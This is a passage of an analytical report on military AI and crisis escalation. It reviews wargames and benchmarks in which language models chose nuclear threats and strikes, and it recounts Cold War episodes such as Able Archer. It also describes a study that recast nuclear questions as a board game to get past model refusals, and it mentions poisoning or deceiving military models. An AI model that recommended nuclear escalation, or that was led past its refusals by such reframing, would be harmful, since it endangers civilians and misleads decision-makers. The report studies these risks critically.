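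1. **The role.** A program told the model that it governed one of eight invented countries, with a history and goals. The same model played all eight, so it was always its own opponent.
2. **The opening.** The game began with an invasion, a cyber-attack or no crisis at all.
3. **The menu.** On each of 14 simulated days, every country picked from a list of 27 actions, which ran from peace talks to nuclear attack.
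4. **The consequences.** A language model described what the actions had led to, and the program put this summary into the next day's prompts.
5. **The score.** Each action had a fixed value, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

The group ran each set-up ten times because a model's answers are partly random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a low temperature the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, and at a high one it gives unlikely answers more often. In the scoring, it takes thirty peace offers to offset one nuclear attack, so a high average may come from two weeks of steady pressure or from a single day of extreme escalation.

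All five models were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases nuclear, and none calmed the situation over the two weeks. GPT-4-Base, which was not trained on human ratings, escalated most. That fits the idea that such training makes models more restrained, but it is only one model.

Lamparth and colleagues had language models play the same simulated stand-off near Taiwan that their teams of experts had played. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive and shifted with changes to the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The game had no nuclear options. The study is unusually valuable because few of these tests have experts play the same game as the models, although the models it tested are now old.

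### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the opposing leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it meant to do and then chose what it actually did. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, which Payne ranked on a hidden scale from −95 to 1,000. The side whose action ranked higher generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

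| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached "limited nuclear use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, with a game against itself counting twice. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but the game included random accidents that replaced a nuclear-level action with a higher one, and two of these moved GPT-5.2 to the top of the scale.

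Payne's paper gives its best-known figure, 95 per cent, for both nuclear threats and nuclear use, though press accounts disagree on which it refers to. In 95 per cent of games, or 20 of 21, both sides at least signalled with nuclear weapons, for example by announcing that they were considering using them. The paper also reports tactical nuclear use, defined as any action at 450 or above on the hidden scale, in 95 per cent of games.

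That definition is too broad. Two of the steps above 450 are threats: one targets major cities and demands surrender, and the other is a final warning. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat although nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If these threats came in three different games and no strike followed, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent. The count is also uncertain because an accident could turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons into their use. Even 81 per cent would be extremely high, given that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

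The models also never made a concession in 329 turns, even a symbolic one, although eight of the available options were concessions. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear moves.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other two models. In games without a deadline, its escalation typically peaked at deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost to both rivals. In games that ended on a fixed turn, its escalation typically peaked between threatening cities and giving a final warning, and it won most of the time. In one game, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a tactical strike and won.

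Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. Still, GPT-5.2's behavior changed too much to ignore, and a model that seems timid in one kind of crisis may act very differently in another.

### Two benchmarks from CSIS

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested models with short questions instead of a few long games. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, they wrote 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then swapped the names of countries to produce 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible answers. The paper lists seven models, though CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* gives the number as eight.

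Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small version of Llama 3.1 recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The larger Llama 3.1 was among the less escalatory models, so a model's family is a poor predictor of its advice. The models were also more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes this difference to training data, which is plausible, but the benchmark didn't test that explanation.

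The same group's second benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), has 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model recommends one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Changing the countries and adding sentences turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

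Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common. Recommendations to threaten or use nuclear weapons made up 8 per cent of answers from Baidu's ERNIE and 23 per cent from GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro advised against any escalation most often (58 per cent), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 per cent).

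The answers were unstable, and all five runs gave the same one on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, this share was 42 per cent. Some disagreement was to be expected, since the researchers used a fairly high temperature and shuffled the order of the answer options each time. But an officer who asks such a model only once cannot tell whether its answer is typical or rare.

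The country a model was advising affected its answers more than the added sentences did. Averaged over all eight models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the models advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest share. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response increased the share of nuclear options by at most 8 percentage points.

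The United States received some of the most aggressive advice in the first benchmark and the least nuclear advice in the second. This doesn't show that models have changed how they treat the United States, because the benchmarks tested different models and measured different things. The first counted attacks and blockades of any kind, and the second counted nuclear options. A finding about which countries a model favours therefore depends on what the researchers counted. Some of the differences between countries may also be sensible. Pakistan's actual posture threatens early nuclear use, and a quarter of a reviewed sample of answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

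### Wording, language and version

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) reduced the crisis to a single move. Nine models advised Alpha, a nuclear power, in the last round of a contest for resources with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch would destroy Beta and win the game with no risk of retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent varied the language and how well Alpha was doing, and ran each combination 30 times.

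When Alpha was already far ahead and didn't need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then added a sentence to the English prompt telling the model to do all its analysis in English, and the launch rate rose to 93 per cent. When the sentence asked for analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. A staff officer could easily add such an instruction to a template without suspecting that it affects more than the language of the answer.

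Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, so reasoning in Japanese brings up different associations. The Japanese reasoning did contain more moral language, but the models' training data are not public, so this explanation remains a guess. Reasoning in Japanese also does not reliably prevent launches. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every language and situation. When Alpha was far ahead, Japanese cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate from 53 to 13 per cent, but French and Portuguese raised it to 100 per cent.

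Results also differed between models from the same company and generation. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none.

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) found a similar gap between two OpenAI models. The experiment described five possible invasions and asked the model to rate its willingness to order each one from 0 to 100. It varied seven facts, such as expected deaths and public opinion, to produce 640 versions, and ran each 100 times. GPT-4o-mini averaged 35, and the larger GPT-4o averaged 2.1.

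For GPT-4o-mini, strong public support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Each of the costs lowered it by 10 points or less, and civilian deaths lowered it least. If optimistic planners put the chance of a quick victory at 70 per cent when it is really 30, the model's advice will move strongly towards war, and the planners may take this advice as independent support for their plan.

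Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most willing to invade of the five models Chupilkin tested, at 39.1, but it was one of the least escalatory in the first CSIS benchmark. A buyer who had read only one of these studies would wrongly predict how the model behaved in the other.

### Simple measures that reduced escalation

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* rebuilt Rivera's game in 2025 to test whether users without technical training could make a model escalate less. It used the version that starts without a crisis and Mistral-7B, a small model that was a hard case because it had little safety training. It tested each change in ten runs.

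| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Make the model first write how it will balance its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make the model first write down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

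The 50-word summary, which resembles guidance a planner might read in a doctrine manual, had little effect. The compulsory written step, which is closer to a procedure, had a much larger one. When that step concerned de-escalation, the share of games with nuclear actions fell from about six in ten to none. Tension still rose during the games, but more slowly.

Making a model write something down first is not enough by itself to reduce escalation, though. Payne's models also had to write an assessment before every move, and Touchent's extra sentence on analysis made launches more likely. The effect probably depends on what the model has to write about, so asking for a paragraph on how to exploit the enemy's weakness would increase escalation.

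Lowering the temperature mainly removes unlikely answers, so it won't help when the most likely answer is escalatory. All the models in the first CSIS benchmark ran at temperature zero and still differed widely. Asking several times and taking the majority answer has the same limit. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of independent runs, a majority of five runs will recommend one only about 6 per cent of the time. If it recommends one in 90 per cent of runs, the majority almost always will.

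The study's escalation score also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A defence ministry would want a model that shows restraint while still protecting the country's interests, which is much harder to test.

### Does the test itself invite escalation?

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its results hardly look like those of one model:

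| Test | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against another nuclear power | Reached limited nuclear use or higher in 17% of appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | The game ends on a fixed turn and territory decides the winner | Did so in 100% of appearances |
| Touchent | One move, no possible retaliation, leaders who "expect you to WIN" | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
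| Nuclear benchmark | One question with five possible answers | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

Several features of the designs could help explain the high figures. Payne's rules gave territory to whoever escalated further, and no rule rewarded peace. A model playing to win had little reason to make concessions, so the lack of them is weaker evidence about its character than it seems. Some scenarios also put strong pressure on the model to escalate. One stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another that "all options must be considered". Both were among the four scenarios with deadlines.

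Touchent designed the test so that launching was always the winning move. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the question as a board game. This made the models comparable, but it also removed refusals that an officer using the same models might well have received.

The menu of answers in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark distorted the models' answers somewhat, but it didn't create their preferences. The researchers asked a sample of the questions again and allowed the answer "None of the above". Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 40 times across all four topics. In 28 of those 40 cases, at least one of two experts judged the model's own proposal to be closest to its usual answer. Of the other 12 proposals, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful.

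Another explanation is that models imitate their training data. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue that these data contain much more writing on coercion and nuclear strategy than on how crises calm down. Payne's set-up would encourage this, since its young, Harvard-educated president and unpredictable premier are barely disguised versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne replies that his three models behaved very differently with the same profiles, and that imitating the Cold War should have led them to manage the crisis carefully. His first point is good, but the second is weaker because strategists have written at length about nuclear options that no leader ever used.

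League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, offer a third explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They ran a game in which AI players represented two nuclear states with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

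They suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets rather than from the model. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves, so they say they don't know which difference mattered. The experiment they propose is inexpensive and worth running. It would use one fixed model and one scenario for a few hundred runs, changing only these two features.

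Different models made different choices in the same game, so the game can't be the whole cause. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities. The model can't be the whole cause either, because GPT-5.2's results differed across the three studies. There was very little nuclear use in the nuclear benchmark, even though it included a list of options, so a list isn't enough to produce nuclear use. Most likely, a goal or a deadline creates pressure to escalate, and models differ in how much pressure it takes. This is a guess, because the studies changed many things at once.

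When players can make free moves, someone has to decide whether each move succeeds. In the preprint *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI judges rule twice on the same 378 moves from nine games, with the same dice rolls. Judges who were free to set each move's difficulty changed 14 to 16 per cent of the outcomes the second time, while judges who could only adjust a number from a rulebook changed 3 to 6 per cent. A game without a menu may therefore avoid one distortion but add another, and its designers should report how often the judge's rulings change when repeated.

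Games between models can show what advice might reach a staff and under which conditions it changes, but even a perfect game couldn't predict what people in a headquarters would decide. They can choose something milder than the advice, as the Army strategists did with Donovan, or something more aggressive. They can also ask again until they get the answer they want.

### A model inside a procedure

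Militaries normally choose their doctrine, but nobody in a defence ministry decided that one model should recommend nuclear threats almost three times as often as another, or that it should respond more to public support than to civilian deaths. These tendencies come from a company's training data and methods, and a staff that consults the model as part of a procedure adopts them without anyone having approved them.

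The models' tendencies can also change while the procedure stays the same, and Hegseth's 30-day target for new models could make this happen often. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini shows how much a change of model can matter, even when the names are similar. Officers who have learned over a year that their software leans towards caution may keep allowing for this after an update has reversed it.

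The more often a staff consults a model, the more likely it is to receive advice that the model rarely gives. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one of ten runs and a staff consults it ten times during a crisis, there is a 65 per cent chance that the recommendation will appear at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the runs are independent. Most officers would probably discard it, but it would be on paper as an option, and somebody might pass it on.

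A headquarters can reduce these problems by fixing the wording of its prompts, keeping one version of the model for as long as possible and repeating the same test questions before every change. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system a staff will use, because its instructions, documents and tools may make it behave differently from the model alone. The prompt template also needs the same review as a paragraph of doctrine, because a phrase such as "our leaders expect to win" may affect the advice more than anything in the manual.

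The choice of test scenarios matters just as much. Real crises have deadlines, and if Payne had used only scenarios without them, GPT-5.2 would have ranked as the most restrained of the three models tested.

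## Whether an adversary can predict a force that uses AI

A headquarters can test a model before relying on its advice, but an opponent usually can't. The opponent has to judge what a force will do from what it has done before, and regular routines make that easier. If a navy fires practice missiles in the same waters every May, its neighbours learn not to worry about them. If a coastguard always radios a ship, then fires a warning shot ahead of it before firing at it, a captain who sees a shot land in front of him knows he can still turn back.

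An enemy can also plan around a routine. On three nights in December 1972, American B-52 bombers approached Hanoi by much the same routes. North Vietnamese missile crews learned where to expect them and shot down six on the third night. A familiar routine can also hide an attack. Egypt held so many exercises near the Suez Canal in 1973 that Israeli intelligence mistook the real preparations that October for another exercise.

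### Predictable to whom?

A force's leaders, its operators and its adversary each need to predict different things about it. Leaders need to know what an order will set off. Bethmann did not learn what mobilisation would set off until 31 July 1914. Operators need to know what their equipment will do next, which the officer who readied the Patriot launchers in April 2003 did not know. An adversary mostly needs to know whether a movement is a drill, a warning or the start of an attack.

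AI could make a force less predictable to its own leaders. In an essay for CSIS, the strategic studies lecturer James Johnson argues that junior commanders under pressure to act faster may change their AI systems' settings without permission, or ignore the systems' advice, and so work against their government's aims. He also expects generals with live data from the front to take over decisions that belong to junior officers. This is an argument rather than evidence, but soldiers have always adapted their equipment in the field, and an inspector is less likely to notice a changed software setting than extra armour on a truck.

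For operators, the main change is from written rules to learned ones. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that rule-based software always gives the same output for the same input, while a machine-learning system may keep changing during use. This slightly overstates the difference, because a trained model can also give the same output for the same input if nobody updates it and its designers remove the randomness. The harder problem for operators is predicting what the model will do with an input they have never tried.

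### A search for signs of attack

The best-known attempt to predict an adversary from its routines is RYAN, a Soviet intelligence programme named after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington group that campaigns to declassify government records, published the speech from Ukrainian KGB files.

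RYAN's agents looked for departures from peacetime habits in Western capitals. They reported on alert levels at bases, the whereabouts of leaders and how late the lights stayed on in defence ministries. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) also describes a computer model that weighted 40,000 military, political and economic factors. It calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power.

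A long list of warning signs produces many false alarms. Suppose agents watch 40 signs, and each appears on 5 per cent of ordinary days for some innocent reason. If the signs are independent, at least one will appear on 87 per cent of ordinary days (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Analysts therefore need to know how many signs a normal day produces and what other events could explain them. In late October 1983 American bases tightened security in response to the bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut, and coded messages between Washington and London increased because of the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony. Both changes could also have been read as signs of a coming attack.

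The collection routine also affected what agents reported. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent alarming information that they themselves did not believe, because Moscow had asked for it.

### The exercise that departed from custom

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 2 to 11 November and differed from earlier years. The National Security Archive (2025) reprints a British report of March 1984 that describes several of the changes, and Jones and his co-editors add others:

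- NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war.
- In earlier years, the forces in the scenario were at General Alert from the start. In 1983, messages sent before the exercise moved them, on paper, from normal readiness up through each alert phase.
- Some American crews taxied their aircraft out of hangars with realistic dummy warheads.
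- In a related exercise beforehand, 170 flights brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

Each change made the training more realistic and the exercise harder to tell from real preparations for war. In February 1984 a confidential Soviet General Staff journal carried a complaint that the year's NATO exercises had been difficult to distinguish from preparations for large-scale aggression. Soviet officers had particular reason to worry because Moscow had used exercises as cover for its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

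The Soviet reaction was unusual too. Jones and colleagues report that the Soviet Union and its allies flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended all other military flights from 4 to 10 November, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them. General Billy Minter, who commanded the US Air Forces in Europe, asked his intelligence chief, Leonard Perroots, whether to raise the real alert level in response. Perroots said there was too little evidence to justify it.

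In 1989 Perroots wrote that a Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", and asked what might have happened if the Americans had raised their alert level. Two senior CIA officials replied that his concerns were partly legitimate. They wrote that without better warning from Washington, another officer in his place might have recommended a precautionary alert, with serious consequences.

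### How alarmed were the Soviet leaders?

Perroots's letter prompted an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. Its 1990 report drew on more than 75 interviews and secret American files. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt a NATO strike or respond to one. It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

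The board wrote before historians could use the Warsaw Pact's archives. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, argues from those archives that the two sides did not come close to war. The East German military knew Able Archer's script beforehand, including NATO's five days of limited nuclear use, and reported that the script didn't reflect NATO's real view of the situation. A Czechoslovak intelligence report covered the exercise in barely more than a page. About a month before the exercise, a senior KGB officer told his East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions on RYAN had not yet been made. Several Soviet generals later denied that anyone had expected an attack.

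Miles also cites a 1984 American estimate noting that the Soviet Union had raised the readiness of only selected air units. A government that expected a nuclear attack would presumably have alerted many more of its forces.

His sources also have gaps. Calm in East Berlin doesn't prove that Moscow was calm, some Soviet leadership records are still closed, and generals may be reluctant to admit they were frightened. Andropov, then the Soviet leader, was in hospital, where conversations may have left no record. A later CIA report concluded that the agency did not know how much of the war scare reflected real fear and how much of it parts of the Soviet system had created or used for their own ends.

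There is good evidence of an unusual military alert, but weak evidence that Soviet leaders were close to ordering a strike. An accident among the alerted units could have been dangerous whatever the leaders believed.

If Miles is right, familiarity with NATO's routines did much to keep the Soviet side calm. Miles quotes a Soviet general who said that his side listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and expected to recognise a real order. This eavesdropping may have made everyone safer, even though NATO would certainly have wanted to stop it. The new message formats made a real order harder to recognise, but apparently not impossible.

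### What AI changes for an observer

The East Germans could learn what NATO planned to rehearse because people had written a script. Not even a trained model's owner has a script of what it will do. But a spy could steal a copy of the model, as experts consulted by the Atlantic Council fear. By running the copy through thousands of imagined crises, the spy might learn to predict it better than the president whose forces use it. The spy would also need the same version, data and instructions, since a language model's choices can change a great deal when any of these differs.

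Software updates can also make a force harder to predict. Official publications describe the 72-hour American air tasking cycle, so a foreign analyst has had years to learn it. An update can change a force's behaviour overnight without any change to its manuals, bases or uniforms. Suppose a country's patrol drones have turned back five kilometres from a border for two years, and new software makes them turn back at two. Officers on the other side will probably look for a political reason, though a programmer may have made the change to save fuel.

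Secrecy makes this worse. A foreign navy can count the Aegis ships in a strait but can't see which have their defences in automatic mode. It also can't tell whether officers spent a week discussing the plan for an air strike or approved it in a minute.

An adversary can also deceive a model by corrupting its training data, feeding false signals to sensors or flooding a decision aid with information that fits no pattern. The experts consulted by the Atlantic Council thought the most likely attacks were blinding reconnaissance sensors, spreading confusing information, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. A successful deception makes a force more predictable to the deceiver and less predictable to its own commanders. But deception can also provoke the response the deceiver wanted to avoid. For example, if one side causes the other's model to detect ships that don't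 exist as a distraction, the model may report an invasion fleet.

Even the suspicion of deception does harm, because a staff that thinks its data may be corrupt has reason to doubt reassuring reports as well as alarming ones.

### Signal, fault or trick?

Governments in a crisis read each other's military movements as messages, which is reliable only if someone intended those movements. If a drone crosses a border, a leader may have sent it as a warning, but it may also have followed a faulty instruction in its software, or a third party may have taken control of it. The same doubt arose over Maultsby's U-2 in October 1962, but the US government could explain that the pilot had lost his way.

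The Atlantic Council expects attackers to exploit this doubt by calling a deliberate attack an "accident" or a "loss of control". It advises NATO not to shift its red lines in response. Keeping them fixed would deny attackers an easy excuse, but some of these claims will be true. If NATO treats every such claim as a lie, a state that really has lost control of a drone gains nothing by admitting it.

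Repetition used to help observers tell accidents from policy. Suppose a drone has a one in a hundred chance of straying across the border on a given night because of a fault. If three drones fail independently, the chance that all three stray on the same night is one in a million, so three crossings almost certainly mean that somebody ordered them. But if the fault is in software that all three share, that chance may be close to one in a hundred, and three crossings are hardly better evidence of intent than one. Attackers could exploit this by sending several drones and blaming a software update.

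Signals of restraint also lose some of their value. If a navy moves its submarines away from an opponent's coast, the move looks like a concession, but less so if the opponent suspects that planning software moved them for maintenance and may send them back tomorrow.

### Where software could be easier to predict

People are not very predictable either. The captains of the Vincennes and the Sides judged the same airliner differently within minutes. A force can install one fixed version of a program on every ship, and it won't get tired, want revenge or behave differently under a new captain. The force can also record the program's inputs and commands for investigators to replay.

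Software is also much easier than a person to test many times. If a system never advises firing in 1,000 varied simulated approaches by harmless aircraft, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate in such conditions is below about 0.3 per cent. Nobody could put one captain through 1,000 realistic trials, and his behaviour would change as he learned from them. The calculation holds only if the simulated approaches resemble real ones, and the ICRC warns that an enemy who behaves in new and deceptive ways can quickly make training data obsolete.

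Consistency also makes a force easier to exploit. An opponent who discovers that a certain flight path confuses one battery can use it to confuse all of them, whereas crews with different habits would not all make the same mistake.

Most of these advantages go to the side that owns the AI. An adversary doesn't see the test results and has little reason to believe a summary of them. It also can't check that the tested version is the one on the ship. So AI could make a force more predictable to its own leaders and less predictable to an adversary.

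### The CSIS simulations of 2023

In early 2023 CSIS ran a game to test how much it matters whether a government understands a rival's AI. The 29 experienced players advised Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons. The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups got the same briefing, except that only one was told the extent of Purple's military AI.

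The crisis had three rounds, and Purple escalated in each, whatever the players did:

1. In the opening dispute, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.
2. Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four Green advisers among others. Players chose a military response and which part of Purple's military network to hit.
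3. Purple launched widespread conventional strikes, including on Green's satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

| Result | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one: choices at the mildest of six levels | 10 | 4 | Not reported |
| Round one: choices at the third level | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | Not reported |
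| Round one: average level of pressure | Similar | Similar | No |
| Preferred targets in the rival's network | Data processing and decision-making | Weapons | No |
| Estimated risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
| Round three: response to the major strikes | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional attack | Yes |

The players' discussions help explain the last result. Those who knew about Purple's AI thought they were signalling to both its leaders and its algorithms, and wanted to leave a way out. Those who didn't know argued for a harder blow to make up for their ignorance and end the fighting. Some of them also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its models with outdated information and make their advice even worse.

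CSIS's conclusion that AI does not pose risks on its own is too strong for this evidence. With 29 players, the game could easily have missed a moderate effect, and no group faced a rival without AI. The one significant difference is also uncertain. CSIS reports at least six comparisons. Even if none of the differences were real, six independent tests would have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual threshold. The players also talked to each other, so one persuasive person could have swayed the whole room.

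Still, the round-three result makes sense, and it suggests that uncertainty about a rival's AI may matter most after fighting has begun. CSIS calls for more players, including more from outside the United States, and more levels of AI capability.

### Do the effects matter more than the AI?

In March 2026, the Atlantic Council published the findings of a workshop it held in Washington with policy experts and scholars. Participants ranked seven possible responses to a fast and lethal attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They tended to put diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, first, followed by conventional strikes, cyber-attacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They saw economic sanctions as a slower tool. They considered a nuclear explosion designed to destroy electronics the most escalatory response and agreed that using one over NATO territory would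 be unacceptable.

They thought the target and the damage would decide how far a conflict escalated, not the use of AI. They even thought that enemy troops close by would seem more escalatory than a swarm of AI-controlled drones. That is plausible, since a government whose soldiers have died is unlikely to ask first whether AI was involved. But it concerns the response to damage that has already happened. Able Archer caused no deaths or damage in 1983, and the danger lay in what each side expected the other to do next. AI is most likely to cause confusion when each side is trying to predict the other's actions.

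The Atlantic Council also recommends that NATO "deter by ambiguity", which means hiding how its sensitive AI systems work while showing that they are resilient. Secrecy would make the systems harder to attack, but if the CSIS result holds, an opponent that lacks this information may strike harder. NATO could keep a model's design secret and still tell others what the system is allowed to do, for instance that it never fires without a person's order. Rivals might not believe this, but they could compare it with what they observe.

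Chinese scholars have published similar concerns. In a 2020 review of Chinese journal articles for CSET, Ryan Fedasiuk found authors who feared that military AI could set off an arms race or unintended escalation. China's government raised a related concern in a December 2021 position paper, which warned against letting military AI worsen strategic miscalculation. In a 2024 CSET review, Sam Bresnick found that Chinese defence experts doubted their armed forces had the data, networks and testing that reliable military AI requires.

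These writings are weak evidence of what Chinese commanders would do, because authors in China publish within political limits and many of the articles are older than today's language models. But they suggest that experts on both sides of a future crisis would doubt that the other side's systems, and perhaps their own, had been tested well.

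## Procedures meant to slow or stop escalation

A shared routine can help in a crisis even if neither side trusts the other's systems. In 1972, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, although they trusted each other very little. Forces under pressure do what they have rehearsed, so a government that wants restraint has to turn it into steps that crews and staffs can rehearse.

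### Four devices from the Cold War

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews cut across each other's bows, flew low over each other's decks and aimed guns at each other. On two consecutive days in May 1967, Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set rules for such encounters. A ship shadowing a fleet must keep clear of its formation, and ships in sight of each other announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals. Neither side may simulate an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other's ships. Each side gives three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping or aircraft. Complaints go through naval attachés, and naval officers review the incidents at a regular meeting.

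American officials reported far fewer serious naval incidents after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. During the Middle East crisis of October 1973, about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded the eastern Mediterranean. Soviet ships practised attacks on American carriers, but there was no serious collision. Better political relations may explain part of the improvement, though it lasted into the early 1980s, when relations were very bad again. The agreement doesn't cover submerged submarines, and in March 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the carrier Kitty Hawk. It also can't prevent a collision that a government wants. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones off Crimea, because Moscow disputed their right to sail there.

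Hotlines let leaders explain their actions to each other faster. In October 1962 one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Kennedy, and the next year the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty, President Johnson told Moscow that carrier aircraft were flying to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the link to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. A hotline does not help if nobody answers it, as in February 2023, when the Chinese defence minister declined an American call about the Chinese balloon that the United States had just shot down.

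Advance notice helps observers tell a drill from an attack. Under an agreement signed in Stockholm in 1986, European and North American states gave 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops and accepted inspectors. That rule would not have required notice of Able Archer, a headquarters exercise with few troops in the field. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have also agreed to announce launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead. Notice helps only if the receiving country passes it on to the people watching for an attack. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket that it had announced weeks before, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. Their warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the case he would have used to order a nuclear launch.

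The two-person rule requires two trained people for any task that gives access to a nuclear weapon, so that each can stop the other. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach. The rule does little to prevent a mistake that both people make. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing they were unarmed, after several successive teams had skipped their checks. Nobody noticed for about a day and a half. The rule also doesn't bind the president, who can order a launch alone.

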